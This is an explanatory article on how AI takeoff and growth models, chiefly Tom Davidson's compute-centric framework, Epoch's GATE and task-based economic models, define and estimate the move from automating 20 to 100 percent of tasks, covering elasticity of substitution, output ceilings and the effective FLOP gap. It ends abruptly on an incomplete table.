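# Automation thresholds in AI takeoff and growth models: how models get from 20 to 100 percent of tasks

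## What does it mean to say that AI can automate a given share of tasks?

Several models of AI progress and economic growth measure AI's progress by the share of human work tasks it can do. Economists and AI forecasters use these models to estimate how quickly AI could go from doing a modest part of the world's work to doing all of it, and how economic output would change along the way. Forecasters often call this transition "takeoff".

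In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated how long AI would take to go from readily automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to readily automating 100 percent. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. The median in his simulations was about three years. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took under 0.8 years and a tenth took over 12.5. The meaning of these estimates depends on the definitions of "task", "readily" and "automate", and on the choice of 20 percent as the starting point.

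### Work as a list of tasks

Davidson defines a "cognitive task" as any part of a job that a person could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and the mental part of physical work. His full *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of a plumber, whose cognitive tasks include making sense of what they see and hear, choosing a plan for the repair, and deciding second by second what to do with their hands. Davidson means very small tasks. "Proofreading a document" is too broad to count as one, because AI might manage some of its subtasks and fail at others.

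In a task-based model, an economy produces its output by completing a list of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. *Automation and Unemployment* (Nakamura and Zeira, 2018) traces this approach to a 1961 paper by Champernowne, and *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) built it into a model of economic growth. A task can stay on the list for centuries while the method changes. Farmers, for example, first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a GPS-guided tractor (Jones and Tonetti, 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*).

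A task is also smaller than a job. Nakamura and Zeira point out that a taxi driver drives, makes commitments to passengers and collects fares. A self-driving car takes over only the driving, though the driver may lose the whole job anyway. Even when a machine can do a task, it may not be used. In Zeira's model, only countries with high productivity adopt labour-saving technology, because it is cheaper to keep employing people where wages are low.

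To turn the list into a percentage, Davidson weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people earned while doing it. If, for example, the world's workers earned $50 trillion that year, and $250 billion of it was for processing invoices, that task would make up 0.5 percent of the total. Fixing the weights at a past date helps because spending on a task tends to fall when machines make it cheap, as has happened with agriculture's share of national income. With up-to-date weights, automating a task would therefore tend to shrink its share of the total. The drawback is that the real list keeps changing as new tasks appear. Davidson concedes this and says the percentage would also be hard to measure in practice.

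Other models count differently. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, spread tasks evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and treat them all alike, so 20 percent in their model is a fifth of the list, where 20 percent in Davidson's is a fifth of the wages. Call the automated share f in every case. (Aghion and colleagues write it as β, as do Jones and Tonetti.)

### Why the remaining tasks matter

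The benefit of automating some tasks depends on how easily more of those tasks can make up for less of the others. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio between two tasks when the relative price of those tasks changes by 1 percent.

Take a law firm whose output depends equally on two tasks, drafting contracts and negotiating them. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of each, a standard formula for output is

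$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x_1^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

One unit of each task gives an output of 1. If AI multiplies the drafting by ten while the negotiating stays the same, output rises only to about 1.8 with σ at 0.5. Even unlimited drafting would bring it no higher than 2, because somebody still has to negotiate. If the two tasks were perfect substitutes, the same tenfold increase in drafting would raise output to 5.5, the plain average of 10 and 1.

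That ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1. Every task is then essential, and the tasks that people still do become bottlenecks, or "weak links". Jones (2026) gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An exact formula relates f and σ to the gain in output. Its main feature, as in the law firm example, is that the slow task limits the gain.

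Most of the models that matter here put σ below 1, but this is an assumption, and not everyone shares it. Nakamura and Zeira put it above 1. They assume that producers take up every new task that comes along, and this makes sense only if a longer list raises output, which it may not do when every item on the list is essential. Jones and Tonetti keep σ below 1 and get round the difficulty by treating inventions as new procedures for doing old tasks. (Aghion and colleagues, like Davidson, use a parameter ρ, where σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so a negative ρ means a σ below 1. Nakamura and Zeira's θ plays the same role as ρ.)

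### What makes the share rise

In some growth models, f follows a path that the modeller picks. Davidson instead ties it to effective compute, which is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Physical computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Davidson adjusts for software because better algorithms get more out of each operation. In his illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might do as much as ten with 2020 software, so an AI training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 would count as 10²⁶ in 2020 terms.

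Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, uses the same quantity in its own model. The paper on that model, *GATE* (2025), cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. Combining hardware and software into one number makes the modelling tractable, but as both Davidson and Epoch's researchers acknowledge, it leaves out other factors, notably training data.

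Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20 percent of them, a difference of 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). He calls this difference the effective FLOP gap and thinks anything from about 1 to about 8 OOMs is plausible.

How fast the world crosses such a gap depends partly on research, which Davidson and Epoch both represent with a semi-endogenous growth model from economics. "Endogenous" means that technology improves because of research inside the model, not at a rate the modeller fixes in advance. "Semi" means that each further advance takes more effort than the last, so progress keeps its pace only while research effort keeps growing. Davidson estimates, from data he admits are shaky, that every doubling of total past spending on software research yields about 1.25 doublings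 of software efficiency. If the world has spent 100 billion dollars so far, the next 1.25 doublings cost another 100 billion, the following 1.25 cost 200 billion, and the 1.25 after those cost 400 billion, so progress slows if the budget stays flat. If AI takes over part of the research, though, research effort can grow much faster than the number of researchers, and a rise in f then helps to cause further rises.

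### Three dates for the same task

The phrase "AI has automated 20 percent of tasks" can mean that AI is able to do those tasks, that AI could readily replace everyone who does them, or that AI has in fact replaced them. Even for a single task, these can become true at widely different dates. Invoice processing, which involves reading a supplier's bill, matching it to an order and approving the payment, is again the example here, with invented years.

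If an AI system can process invoices as accurately as a clerk, the task is technically automatable. For Davidson to say that AI can "readily perform" the task, two more conditions must hold: reorganising the work around the system must be profitable, and an organisation that made this a priority must be able to finish the reorganisation within a year. A system that could process invoices only after a company spent five years rebuilding its accounts department would not qualify.

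In year 2, there are enough computer chips to run the system on every invoice that clerks now handle. AI could "readily automate" the task in Davidson's sense only at this point. In the email example from his full report, if people write a billion emails a day, AI replaces them only when it can write more than a billion equally useful ones. He expects a short delay between AI being able to do a task and there being enough chips for it to do all of that task. In his simulations, a shortage of computing power to run AI seldom holds automation back, and he estimated in 2023 that renting enough to match a human brain would cost about 10 dollars an hour.

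In year 8, the task becomes economically automated, meaning that AI actually processes most invoices. Companies have replaced their old software, auditors have accepted the new procedure, and the clerks have moved to other work.

Both ends of Davidson's interval are "year 2" dates. He assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it, and says his simulations therefore probably overstate how fast world output grows. He distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the speed at which AI becomes able to replace people, from impact takeoff, the speed at which its effects on the world grow. Impact takeoff can be the faster of the two. Suppose adoption runs eight years behind capability at the 20 percent mark but only four years behind at 100 percent, because more capable systems are easier to install. If capability takes five years to get from 20 to 100 percent, adoption takes one year.

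The models differ on which of these things f measures, so 20 percent in one model can describe a very different world from 20 percent in another. In GATE, f is the share of tasks that AI could do with a given amount of effective compute, and a separate calculation determines how much computation goes to doing them. In the models of Aghion and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti, f is the share that machines actually do, including every earlier kind of machine, such as combine harvesters. Davidson's percentages cover only AI, and his weights come from work that people were still paid to do in 2020.

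### Why start at 20 percent?

Davidson calls his starting point "fairly arbitrary". He wanted a level at which AI would clearly matter to the whole economy but would not yet have transformed it. He thought 5 percent was too low, since a few one-off successes such as self-driving vehicles could account for it, and 50 percent was too high, since AI might already have nearly transformative effects by then.

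He also put a dollar value on the 20 percent. World output was about 100 trillion dollars a year, and roughly half of it paid for human labour. A fifth of that half is 10 trillion dollars a year, which is what AI could add if organisations deployed it wherever it was profitable. By the same calculation, 5 percent would be worth 2.5 trillion and 50 percent would be worth 25 trillion. Davidson notes that the 10 trillion may be a bit high because many of the tasks behind those wages are partly physical.

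He considered measuring takeoff by economic growth instead, for instance as the time it takes for growth in world output to go from 5 to 30 percent a year. Statisticians already measure growth, which is an advantage. But bottlenecks could keep output from responding until long after AI had become very capable, and he cared mainly about the capability. Because he chose to measure automation, the three-year figure means little without its thresholds. Starting at 10 percent of tasks would make the interval longer, even if AI improved just as fast.

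The meaning of 100 percent also differs between models. In Davidson's model, it covers only cognitive tasks. GATE doesn't separate cognitive from manual work, so its f covers all labour tasks, and full automation includes a plumber's physical work as well as their judgement. This makes 100 percent a more demanding threshold in GATE, even though Epoch's researchers took the idea of the FLOP gap from Davidson.

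### Three families of model

Davidson's compute-centric framework estimates how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20 percent of cognitive work to automating all of it, then simulates how quickly investment and AI-assisted research would supply that growth. Epoch's GATE model covers the whole economy and links effective compute to the automation of all labour tasks. In it, an imaginary planner chooses how much to consume and how much to invest in AI to make people as well off as possible over time. The task-based growth models that follow Aghion and colleagues mostly leave out the engineering of AI. They show how output, wages and growth change as f, the automated share of tasks, rises and the tasks that remain with people are hard to do without.

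## How much does automating part of the work raise output?

In a task-based model with σ below 1, automating half of all tasks at least doubles output if the displaced workers find other work and there is enough AI to match their pace. With Davidson's preferred value of σ, automating half of all tasks raises output at most eightfold, however much AI there is. All three families of model build on this arithmetic.

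### The smallest and largest gain

A hypothetical economy has 100 equally important tasks and 100 workers, one on each task. Each worker produces one unit, and total output is 1. AI then takes over 50 of the tasks. The 50 displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has two workers and produces two units.

If AI also produces two units of each of its own tasks, every task has doubled, and so has output. More generally, when AI automates a share f, people concentrate on the remaining 1 − f, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − f) times as much labour as before. If AI keeps pace with them, output rises by the same factor:

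$$\text{minimum gain} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

The elasticity σ doesn't matter here, because all tasks grow in proportion and no task has to make up for another.

For the largest possible gain, suppose that AI produces unlimited amounts of its tasks. In the formula for the law firm, each task enters with the exponent (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below 1. A task with unlimited output therefore contributes a term of zero, and only the human tasks are left in the sum. They make up a share 1 − f of the list and each has an output of 1/(1 − f), so total output is

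$$Y = \left[(1-f)\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}} = \left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

Davidson uses the same formula in different notation. He raises 1/(1 − f) to the power 1 + 1/(−ρ) and sets ρ at −0.5, which makes the power 3. This ρ corresponds to a σ of 2/3, for which 1/(1 − σ) is also 3. The ranges he gives are consistent with this. At 20 percent automation, 1/(1 − f) and its cube are 1.25 and 1.95, which he rounds to "1.2X – 2X". At 50 percent they are 2 and 8, and at 75 percent they are 4 and 64, the last of which he rounds to 60.

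Real tasks aren't equally important, so simply counting them can understate the gain from automation. Jones and Tonetti argue that the tasks people are worst at, which therefore absorb the most labour, tend to be automated first. Automating a fifth of tasks would then free more than a fifth of workers and raise output by more than the formula suggests. Weighting each task by the wages people earn from it, as Davidson does, corrects for this.

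The minimum gain requires a lot of AI. In the example, AI has to produce two units of each of 50 tasks, which is as much as the entire human workforce produces. With half as much AI, enough to replace the 50 displaced workers one for one, output would rise by 50 percent instead of doubling, because some people would have to keep working on tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, proves more generally that output in AI research can't exceed the combined supply of human and AI labour, whatever share of the tasks AI can do. In Davidson's model, a task counts as automated only if AI matches people's output on it.

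Output climbs slowly towards the ceiling as AI increases beyond the minimum. If AI does half the tasks and σ is 2/3, producing 10 units of each automated task multiplies output by 3.8, producing 100 units multiplies it by 6.1, and producing 1,000 units multiplies it by 7.3.

### Why most of the gain comes at the end

The table shows output as a multiple of its level before any automation. It includes a σ of 0.3 because Jones and Tonetti use that value.

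| Automated share (f) | Minimum gain | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling, σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 4 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 64 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The gains depend on the share of tasks left for people. With σ at 2/3, each halving of that share multiplies the ceiling on output by eight. Going from 98 to 99 percent automation halves the human share, so it raises the ceiling by the same factor as automating the first 50 percent of tasks. Automating the first 20 percent reduces the human share from 100 to 80 percent, so even unlimited AI can only roughly double output at that point.

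The largest numbers in the table are ceilings, not forecasts. With 99 percent of tasks automated and σ at 2/3, AI would have to do about a million times as much of each automated task as people did before automation for output to reach even a quarter of the millionfold ceiling. Near full automation, the supply of AI is likely to limit output well before the remaining human tasks do.

Jones concludes that growth can't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone. In slides for a 2026 talk, he says that making 17 out of 20 links infinitely strong "can have modest effects". The size of the effect depends on whether the people who used to work on those 17 links move to the other three. At a σ of 0.3, output rises about 15-fold if they all do, but only a little more than doubles if none do.

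### If displaced workers cannot move

Suppose the 50 displaced workers in the example stay idle. The remaining tasks still have one worker each, so their output stays at one unit, and the ceiling becomes

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

The exponent is one less than before, so with half the tasks automated and σ at 2/3, the ceiling is 4 instead of 8. Davidson explains the 50 percent case in the same two steps. Output doubles because people move to the remaining tasks, and unlimited AI could then raise it "a further 4X".

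The minimum rise in output also changes. It is zero if AI produces only as much as the people it replaced and those people do no other work.

Davidson assumes that people move immediately, and he lists this among the limitations of his framework. He thinks the error matters more if AI takes over whole jobs than if it takes over parts of them, since someone who loses part of a job can simply spend more time on the rest. He cites Brynjolfsson (2018), who found that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning but that few could be fully automated with it. Jones makes a similar point about the wages of radiologists, who do more than read scans and would still have other work if AI read them. Someone whose whole job disappears has to find a new occupation, which can take years. (GATE treats the movement of workers as a setting.)

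The formula also helps explain an example Jones uses to show how much weak links limit output. His rule is that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by that task's share of GDP. Software is 2 percent of US GDP, so having infinite software today would make Americans only about 2 percent richer.

This rule is a good approximation to the ceiling without reallocation when σ is 0.5. The power σ/(1 − σ) is then 1, and 1/(1 − 0.02) is about 1.02. Other assumptions change the answer, but it stays small:

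| Gain from unlimited software | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves to other tasks | 0.9% | 2.0% | 4.1% |
| Displaced workers move freely | 2.9% | 4.1% | 6.2% |

The example depends on the share being small, at 2 percent, so it is of little use for predicting the effect of AI that takes over a large share. Balsinde (2026), summarising a talk on Jones and Tonetti's paper, describes the assumption as infinite productivity in "current software tasks". Software that could also do accounting, legal work and customer service would raise f, and the gain would then depend on how far f rose, as the first table shows.

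### How much do economists know about σ?

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. As σ falls towards 0, the ceiling falls to the minimum gain of 1/(1 − f), because more of one task can't make up for less of another. As σ rises towards 1, the ceiling rises without limit. Epoch AI's GATE sets σ at 0.61, with a range from 0.17 to 0.83. At 50 percent automation, the ceiling is about 6 for the central value and runs from 2.3 to 59 across the range.

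The modellers mostly infer σ from research on how easily firms substitute capital for labour, which is a different quantity. Jones and Tonetti cite three such studies. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined many earlier estimates and argued for an average of 0.3. Young (2025) found values of around 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) found 0.5 to 0.7.

Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper bounds on σ. When wages rise, firms can use more of the tasks that machines already do, and can also give machines tasks that people used to do. Estimates of capital-labour substitution capture both responses, but σ covers only the first, so they choose 0.3, at the low end of the estimates. If they are right, Davidson's 2/3 is probably too high, and his ceiling of 8 at 50 percent automation should be closer to 3.

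They also cite the share of US business income that goes to computers and other information technology. It rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. If σ is below 1, spending on a task falls as the task gets cheaper, so we would expect this decline. Computers also took on new tasks in that time, which should have raised their share, so the decline is fairly good evidence that σ is below 1, though we can't tell from it whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7.

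None of this evidence comes from AI replacing people across a large share of tasks, and the modellers acknowledge that their evidence is limited. Davidson calls his evidence on the strength of bottlenecks "weakly-relevant". Tadepalli writes that "no estimate of σ exists" for the tasks within AI research, and uses GATE's 0.61. He also lists a value of 0.5 from Korinek and Suh's (2024) model, and notes that they, Davidson and Epoch's researchers all relied on economy-wide estimates for capital and labour.

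### Research output, machines and experiments

The same arithmetic applies to research if "output" means the amount of research done in a year. Under the same conditions as before, automating half of all research tasks would at least double that amount. Tadepalli derives the same ceiling for AI research that Davidson uses for GDP, and uses it to work out when AI progress could accelerate without more chips or more human researchers.

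Doubling research doesn't necessarily double the speed of progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Tadepalli's model allows for this duplication. Davidson also warns that the boost is short-term, because of the diminishing returns in his semi-endogenous model.

So far, labour and AI have been the only inputs. Davidson's full simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, adds capital, meaning machines and equipment. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research, each combining capital, labour and effective compute. Davidson assumes that capital performs a fixed fraction of the tasks and that neither people nor AI can do them, so a factory with unlimited AI engineers would still be limited by its number of machines.

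Including capital brings the minimum gain at 20 percent automation closer to the 10 trillion dollars a year that Davidson expects AI to be able to add at that level. If we leave out capital, the minimum gain is 25 percent of world output, or about 25 trillion dollars a year. But labour earns only about half of world income. If the other half goes to a fixed stock of capital, 25 percent more labour raises output by about 11 percent, or 11 trillion dollars, when σ is 2/3.

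Capital also puts a ceiling on output, even after AI has automated every cognitive task. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would multiply GDP by about 6 and hardware research by about 100. Jones and Tonetti report that capital earned an average of 35 percent of income in US private business between 1950 and 2023. Putting that share into the formula for workers who can't move, with capital as the fixed input instead, gives a ceiling of 2.9 times when σ is 0.5 and 8.2 times when σ is 2/3. Davidson's guess of 6 for GDP is therefore reasonable if σ is near the top of the range modellers use, but generous if Jones and Tonetti are right that σ is about 0.3.

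A limit of 6 would rule out much of the first table, including the ceiling of 8 at 50 percent automation and even the minimum gain of 10 at 90 percent, at least until the economy had built more machines. Hardware research has a higher limit. A huge number of excellent engineers could probably improve chip designs a great deal with today's laboratories, but they couldn't increase the supply of houses or food nearly as much with today's equipment. A model can therefore show research speeding up dramatically while GDP rises much less.

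In software research, the main physical input is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. If computing power is scarce, a laboratory with a million AI researchers may be unable to test most of their ideas.

The evidence on how much this would slow research conflicts. Tadepalli reports two estimates by Whitfill and Wu (2025) of how easily research labour can substitute for research computing power. When they counted all research computing, the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips and that there is no ceiling. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments achieves almost nothing. Tadepalli's own model leaves out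 experimental computing, which he considers one of the biggest potential bottlenecks to an explosion in AI progress.

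## How does the compute-centric framework get from 20 to 100 percent?

Davidson estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective FLOP gap between 20 and 100 percent of cognitive tasks by the average speed of crossing it. He puts the gap at 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). The speed is the number of OOMs by which the effective compute in the world's largest training run grows each year. At an average of 0.5 OOMs a year, takeoff lasts 8 years.

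This simple version leaves out any help that AI gives to AI research. That help speeds up progress as AI crosses the gap, so Davidson has to simulate the process year by year, using the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI's researchers programmed the model and built a website where anyone can change the inputs, as *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes.

### The evidence for a gap of four OOMs

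In 2023, Davidson thought AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks, so nobody could directly measure the gap between 20 and 100 percent. He relied on indirect evidence from AI training, brains and workplaces. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives each kind of evidence a weight from 1 to 5.

The gap can't be wider than the distance from existing AI to full automation. Davidson based his estimate of the training compute needed for full automation on Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra. She used comparisons with biology and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI with 2020 algorithms. Her median was 10³⁵ FLOP. Davidson raised this to 10³⁶ because AI that can do every cognitive task is a harder target. The largest training run he knew of in 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the gap had to be less than about 12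 OOMs.

The weakness of AI at the time tightens this limit. Davidson thought that even 300 times as much effective compute, about 10²⁷ FLOP, would not produce AI that could do 20 percent of the work. That leaves at most 9 OOMs. He also noted that the economic value of AI had been doubling roughly every two years while training runs grew tenfold. Going from 1 to 20 percent of tasks takes just over four doublings, so on this trend the 20 percent mark lies above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and the gap is below 7.5 OOMs. (His summary attaches the 7.5 to the first limit, apparently by mistake.)

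He gives the most weight to training requirements, but the limit they set is only as reliable as the estimate that full automation takes 10³⁶ FLOP. His best guess for the gap would fall to 2 or 3 OOMs if 10³⁰ FLOP were enough, and rise to 5 or 6 if 10³⁸ or more were needed.

A second kind of evidence comes from how language models improved with scale. OpenAI's GPT-3 used about 100 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson assumed that its algorithms were also about three times as efficient, for a combined difference of 2.5 OOMs. After comparing the two, he guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of language tasks would need about two more improvements of that size, or 5 OOMs, to do them all. He lowered this to 4 because researchers had since found more efficient ways to scale up training, then raised it back to about 5 because the economy includes more than language tasks. These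 estimates depend on his impression of how much better one model was than another, which he calls "extremely rough".

Benchmarks provide more systematic evidence. Lukas Finnveden extrapolated the scores of GPT models on a range of language tests and found that the models would pass 90 percent on the first test 4 or 5 OOMs before they did on the last. This is close to what Davidson wants to know, which is how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Davidson then subtracted about one OOM for better training methods and added two because real work is more varied than a set of language tests, and again arrived at 5.

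Some tasks may also need kinds of training that use much more computation. AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as GPT-1 but took about 20,000 times as much computation to train. If part of the economy needs AI trained in that way, the gap could be wider than 4 OOMs. But the range can be narrow for a single skill. Davidson estimated that going from an intermediate amateur at the board game Go to the best player in the world takes 1 to 3 OOMs.

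Davidson gets a smaller gap when he uses evidence from human brains. From studies of brain volume and IQ, he estimated that a 10 percent larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase, which is about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, would therefore add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. He thinks that would roughly cover the range from doing less than 20 percent of cognitive work to doing all of it. An AI model ten times larger would also need about ten times as much data, so training it would take 100 times as much compute, or 2 OOMs. He gets 1 OOM if he uses a narrower IQ range, or if he assumes that a larger model needs no extra data, since people with larger brains get no extra years of experience. With both changes, he gets 0.5 OOMs.

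Davidson admits that this extrapolation is heroic, since healthy adult brains differ in size by far less than a factor of ten. The extrapolation also puts all ability on a single scale. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head, but it can do almost nothing else. If AI is similarly uneven, it could automate 20 percent of work long before it could do the rest.

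Comparisons between species are even looser. The difference between chimpanzees and humans suggests 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. The difference between rats and humans suggests 4 to 6, assuming that rats could do a fifth of human cognitive work if evolution had selected them for it. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

The difficulty of automating only part of a job is another reason to expect a smaller gap. Suppose AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Producing that plan may take someone so long that using the AI isn't worthwhile. Davidson gives a simple example with 100 small tasks. Every larger piece of work requires 90 of them, and partial automation is practical only once AI can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the small tasks in random order, employers can automate very little until it can do almost 90 of the 100, but nearly everything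 by the time it has mastered the last few.

Davidson gives this argument a weight of 4, although it provides a direction but no number. The argument depends partly on his definition of "readily", which allows only a year for reorganising the work. If AI took decades to cross the gap, companies would have time to redesign jobs around partial automation. He expects AI to cross even a large gap in less than 20 years.

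The last kind of evidence is horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors. It is roughly the amount of work a model has to do before its developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. A month-long task requires about 260,000 times as much of this work as a ten-second one. So if short tasks are enough to train AI for the first 20 percent of work but the rest requires month-long ones, the gap is more than 5 OOMs. Davidson gives this a weight of only 2, because the usefulness of the concept is debatable and he doesn't know whether early and late systems would differ in this way.

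| Evidence | Gap it suggests (OOMs) | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirements for full automation | Below about 12 | 5 |
| Limits of AI in 2022 | Below about 9 | 3 |
| Differences in difficulty between tasks | About 5 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale in one domain | About 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | About 3 | 2 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 |
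| Horizon length | Above 5 | 2 |

The weighted average of the five rows that suggest a size is 4.2, counting "above 5" as 5. The best guess of 4, which no single row suggests, is therefore a compromise between evidence from AI, which suggests about 5, and evidence from brains, which suggests 2 or 3. The evidence from AI is more directly relevant, but it includes adjustments of one or two OOMs based on Davidson's judgement. A gap of 3 or 5 would be about as easy to defend.

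### From training compute to a share of tasks

The Full Takeoff Model requires an estimate of what AI can do at every point in the gap. In Davidson's best-guess scenario, a training run of 10³² effective FLOP produces AI that can perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and one of 10³⁶ produces AI that can perform all of them. Both figures are measured in FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The 20 percent threshold is set 4 OOMs below the 100 percent threshold, so it depends on both the Bio Anchors estimate and the estimate of the gap.

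For shares between 20 and 100 percent, Davidson interpolates between the two requirements. If each OOM added the same share of tasks, for example, AI would be able to perform 40 percent at 10³³ FLOP, 60 percent at 10³⁴ and 80 percent at 10³⁵. The shape of this curve matters because AI that can do more of the tasks early on can also help with research early on. (The automated share f here means the share of tasks that AI could do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* calls the level of automation A.)

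The requirements don't change during a simulation. Once the effective compute in the largest training run passes the requirement for a task, AI can perform that task.

### How fast the largest training run grows

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software efficiency} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{dollars spent}$$

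The speed is the sum of the three growth rates, because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Davidson uses continuously compounded rates, so 230 percent a year is one order of magnitude (OOM) a year.

All three can grow faster after what Davidson calls "wake-up", when governments, companies and investors recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. In his best-guess scenario, this happens when AI could readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which he estimates would be worth about 3 trillion dollars a year. He put the world's annual spending at about 100 billion dollars on hardware research and about 20 billion on AI software research, so both had plenty of room to grow.

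| Annual growth | Before wake-up | After wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on software research | 20% | 25% |
| Software efficiency | 25% | 31% |
| Spending on hardware research | 4% | 17% |
| FLOP per dollar | About 25% | About 25% at first, rising slowly towards 88% |
| Spending on the largest training run | About 75% until 2030, then in step with the world's computing power | 97% at first, later 22% |

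The *Takeoff speeds report* describes these estimates as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". For software, Davidson used ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Every 16 months, better algorithms had halved the computation needed to reach a given score, while research spending grew by about 20 percent a year. This implies 2.5 doublings of efficiency for every doubling of total past spending. He cut this to 1.25, following Bio Anchors, because researchers can measure progress on an image test much more easily than progress towards AI that doesn't yet exist. With spending growing at 25 percent a year, software efficiency doubles about every 2.2 years.

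Hardware research has had better returns. For graphics processors, the chips commonly used to train AI, each doubling of total past research spending came with about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar between 2006 and 2022. If total past spending grew by 17 percent a year, FLOP per dollar would grow by 88 percent a year. But that total includes decades of research, so a few years of larger budgets change it only slightly. If annual spending suddenly started growing at 17 percent instead of 5, the total's growth rate would take about eight years to reach 10 percent. So for much of takeoff, hardware improves much more slowly than 88 percent a year. Davidson also assumes that returns fall as chips approach physical limits.

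Spending on the largest training run can grow because the world makes more AI chips or because one developer uses a larger share of them. To estimate growth in chip production, Davidson looked at the growth of chip companies, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in the Second World War, and settled on 22 percent a year.

The share of chips can grow faster, but only for a while. The world's graphics processors in 2022 could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year. Davidson thinks one training run could realistically use at most about a tenth of that, for example by taking 30 percent of the world's computing power for four months. That would have been roughly 1,000 times the largest run at the time, but he expected only 1 or 2 orders of magnitude of room for growth to remain by 2030.

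After wake-up, he has the share grow by about 75 percent a year until it reaches the limit, which means it roughly doubles every year. (His summary describes this as tripling, which doesn't match the growth rate.)

Wake-up comes at 6 percent of tasks, so the whole interval from 20 to 100 percent comes later. The rates before wake-up mainly affect when takeoff begins, but they also affect how much room is left to increase the share of chips used in one training run. Davidson points out that, counterintuitively, takeoff is slower if developers scale up their training runs before AI is very capable, because they have less room to do so during takeoff.

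A single moment of wake-up is a simplification, since investors are unlikely to all change their minds at once. Davidson doesn't model their incentives, and he calls his treatment of investment "hacky".

The three growth rates after wake-up add up to about 150 percent a year, or just under 0.7 OOMs. At this pace, effective compute grows by about 2 OOMs in the first three years. By then, the largest training run's share of the world's chips has risen tenfold and, if there was only 1 OOM of room, has reached its limit. Growth then slows to about 0.4 OOMs a year, even though better hardware is starting to help, and the other 2 OOMs take about five more years. This gives the simple version's total of 8 years.

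The same calculation with a gap of 2 orders of magnitude gives about 3 years. Halving the gap more than halves the interval, because a developer can cover much of a small gap by taking a larger share of existing chips.

### The feedback from automation

At each step, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model uses the effective compute in the largest training run to calculate which tasks AI can do, and then how much research and economic output people, machines and AI can produce together. That output determines how much software and hardware improve and how much spending grows before the next step, which together determine the size of the next training run.

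AI's effect on research multiplies the effect of investment. If rising budgets double the human effort going into hardware research and automation doubles it again, total research effort is four times as large. Automation also increases spending on training by raising GDP growth. If it raises growth from 3 to 7 percent a year, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

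These effects are small at first. Using a simplified version of the model without bottlenecks, the *Takeoff speeds report* finds that automation starts to matter relative to rising investment for software and hardware when AI has automated about 25 percent of cognitive tasks. For spending, this happens at about 45 percent. Bottlenecks would raise both figures somewhat.

Davidson ran the full model with his best-guess inputs both with and without AI automation:

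| Version | Years from 20 to 100 percent | Average growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple version | 8 | 3.2-fold a year |
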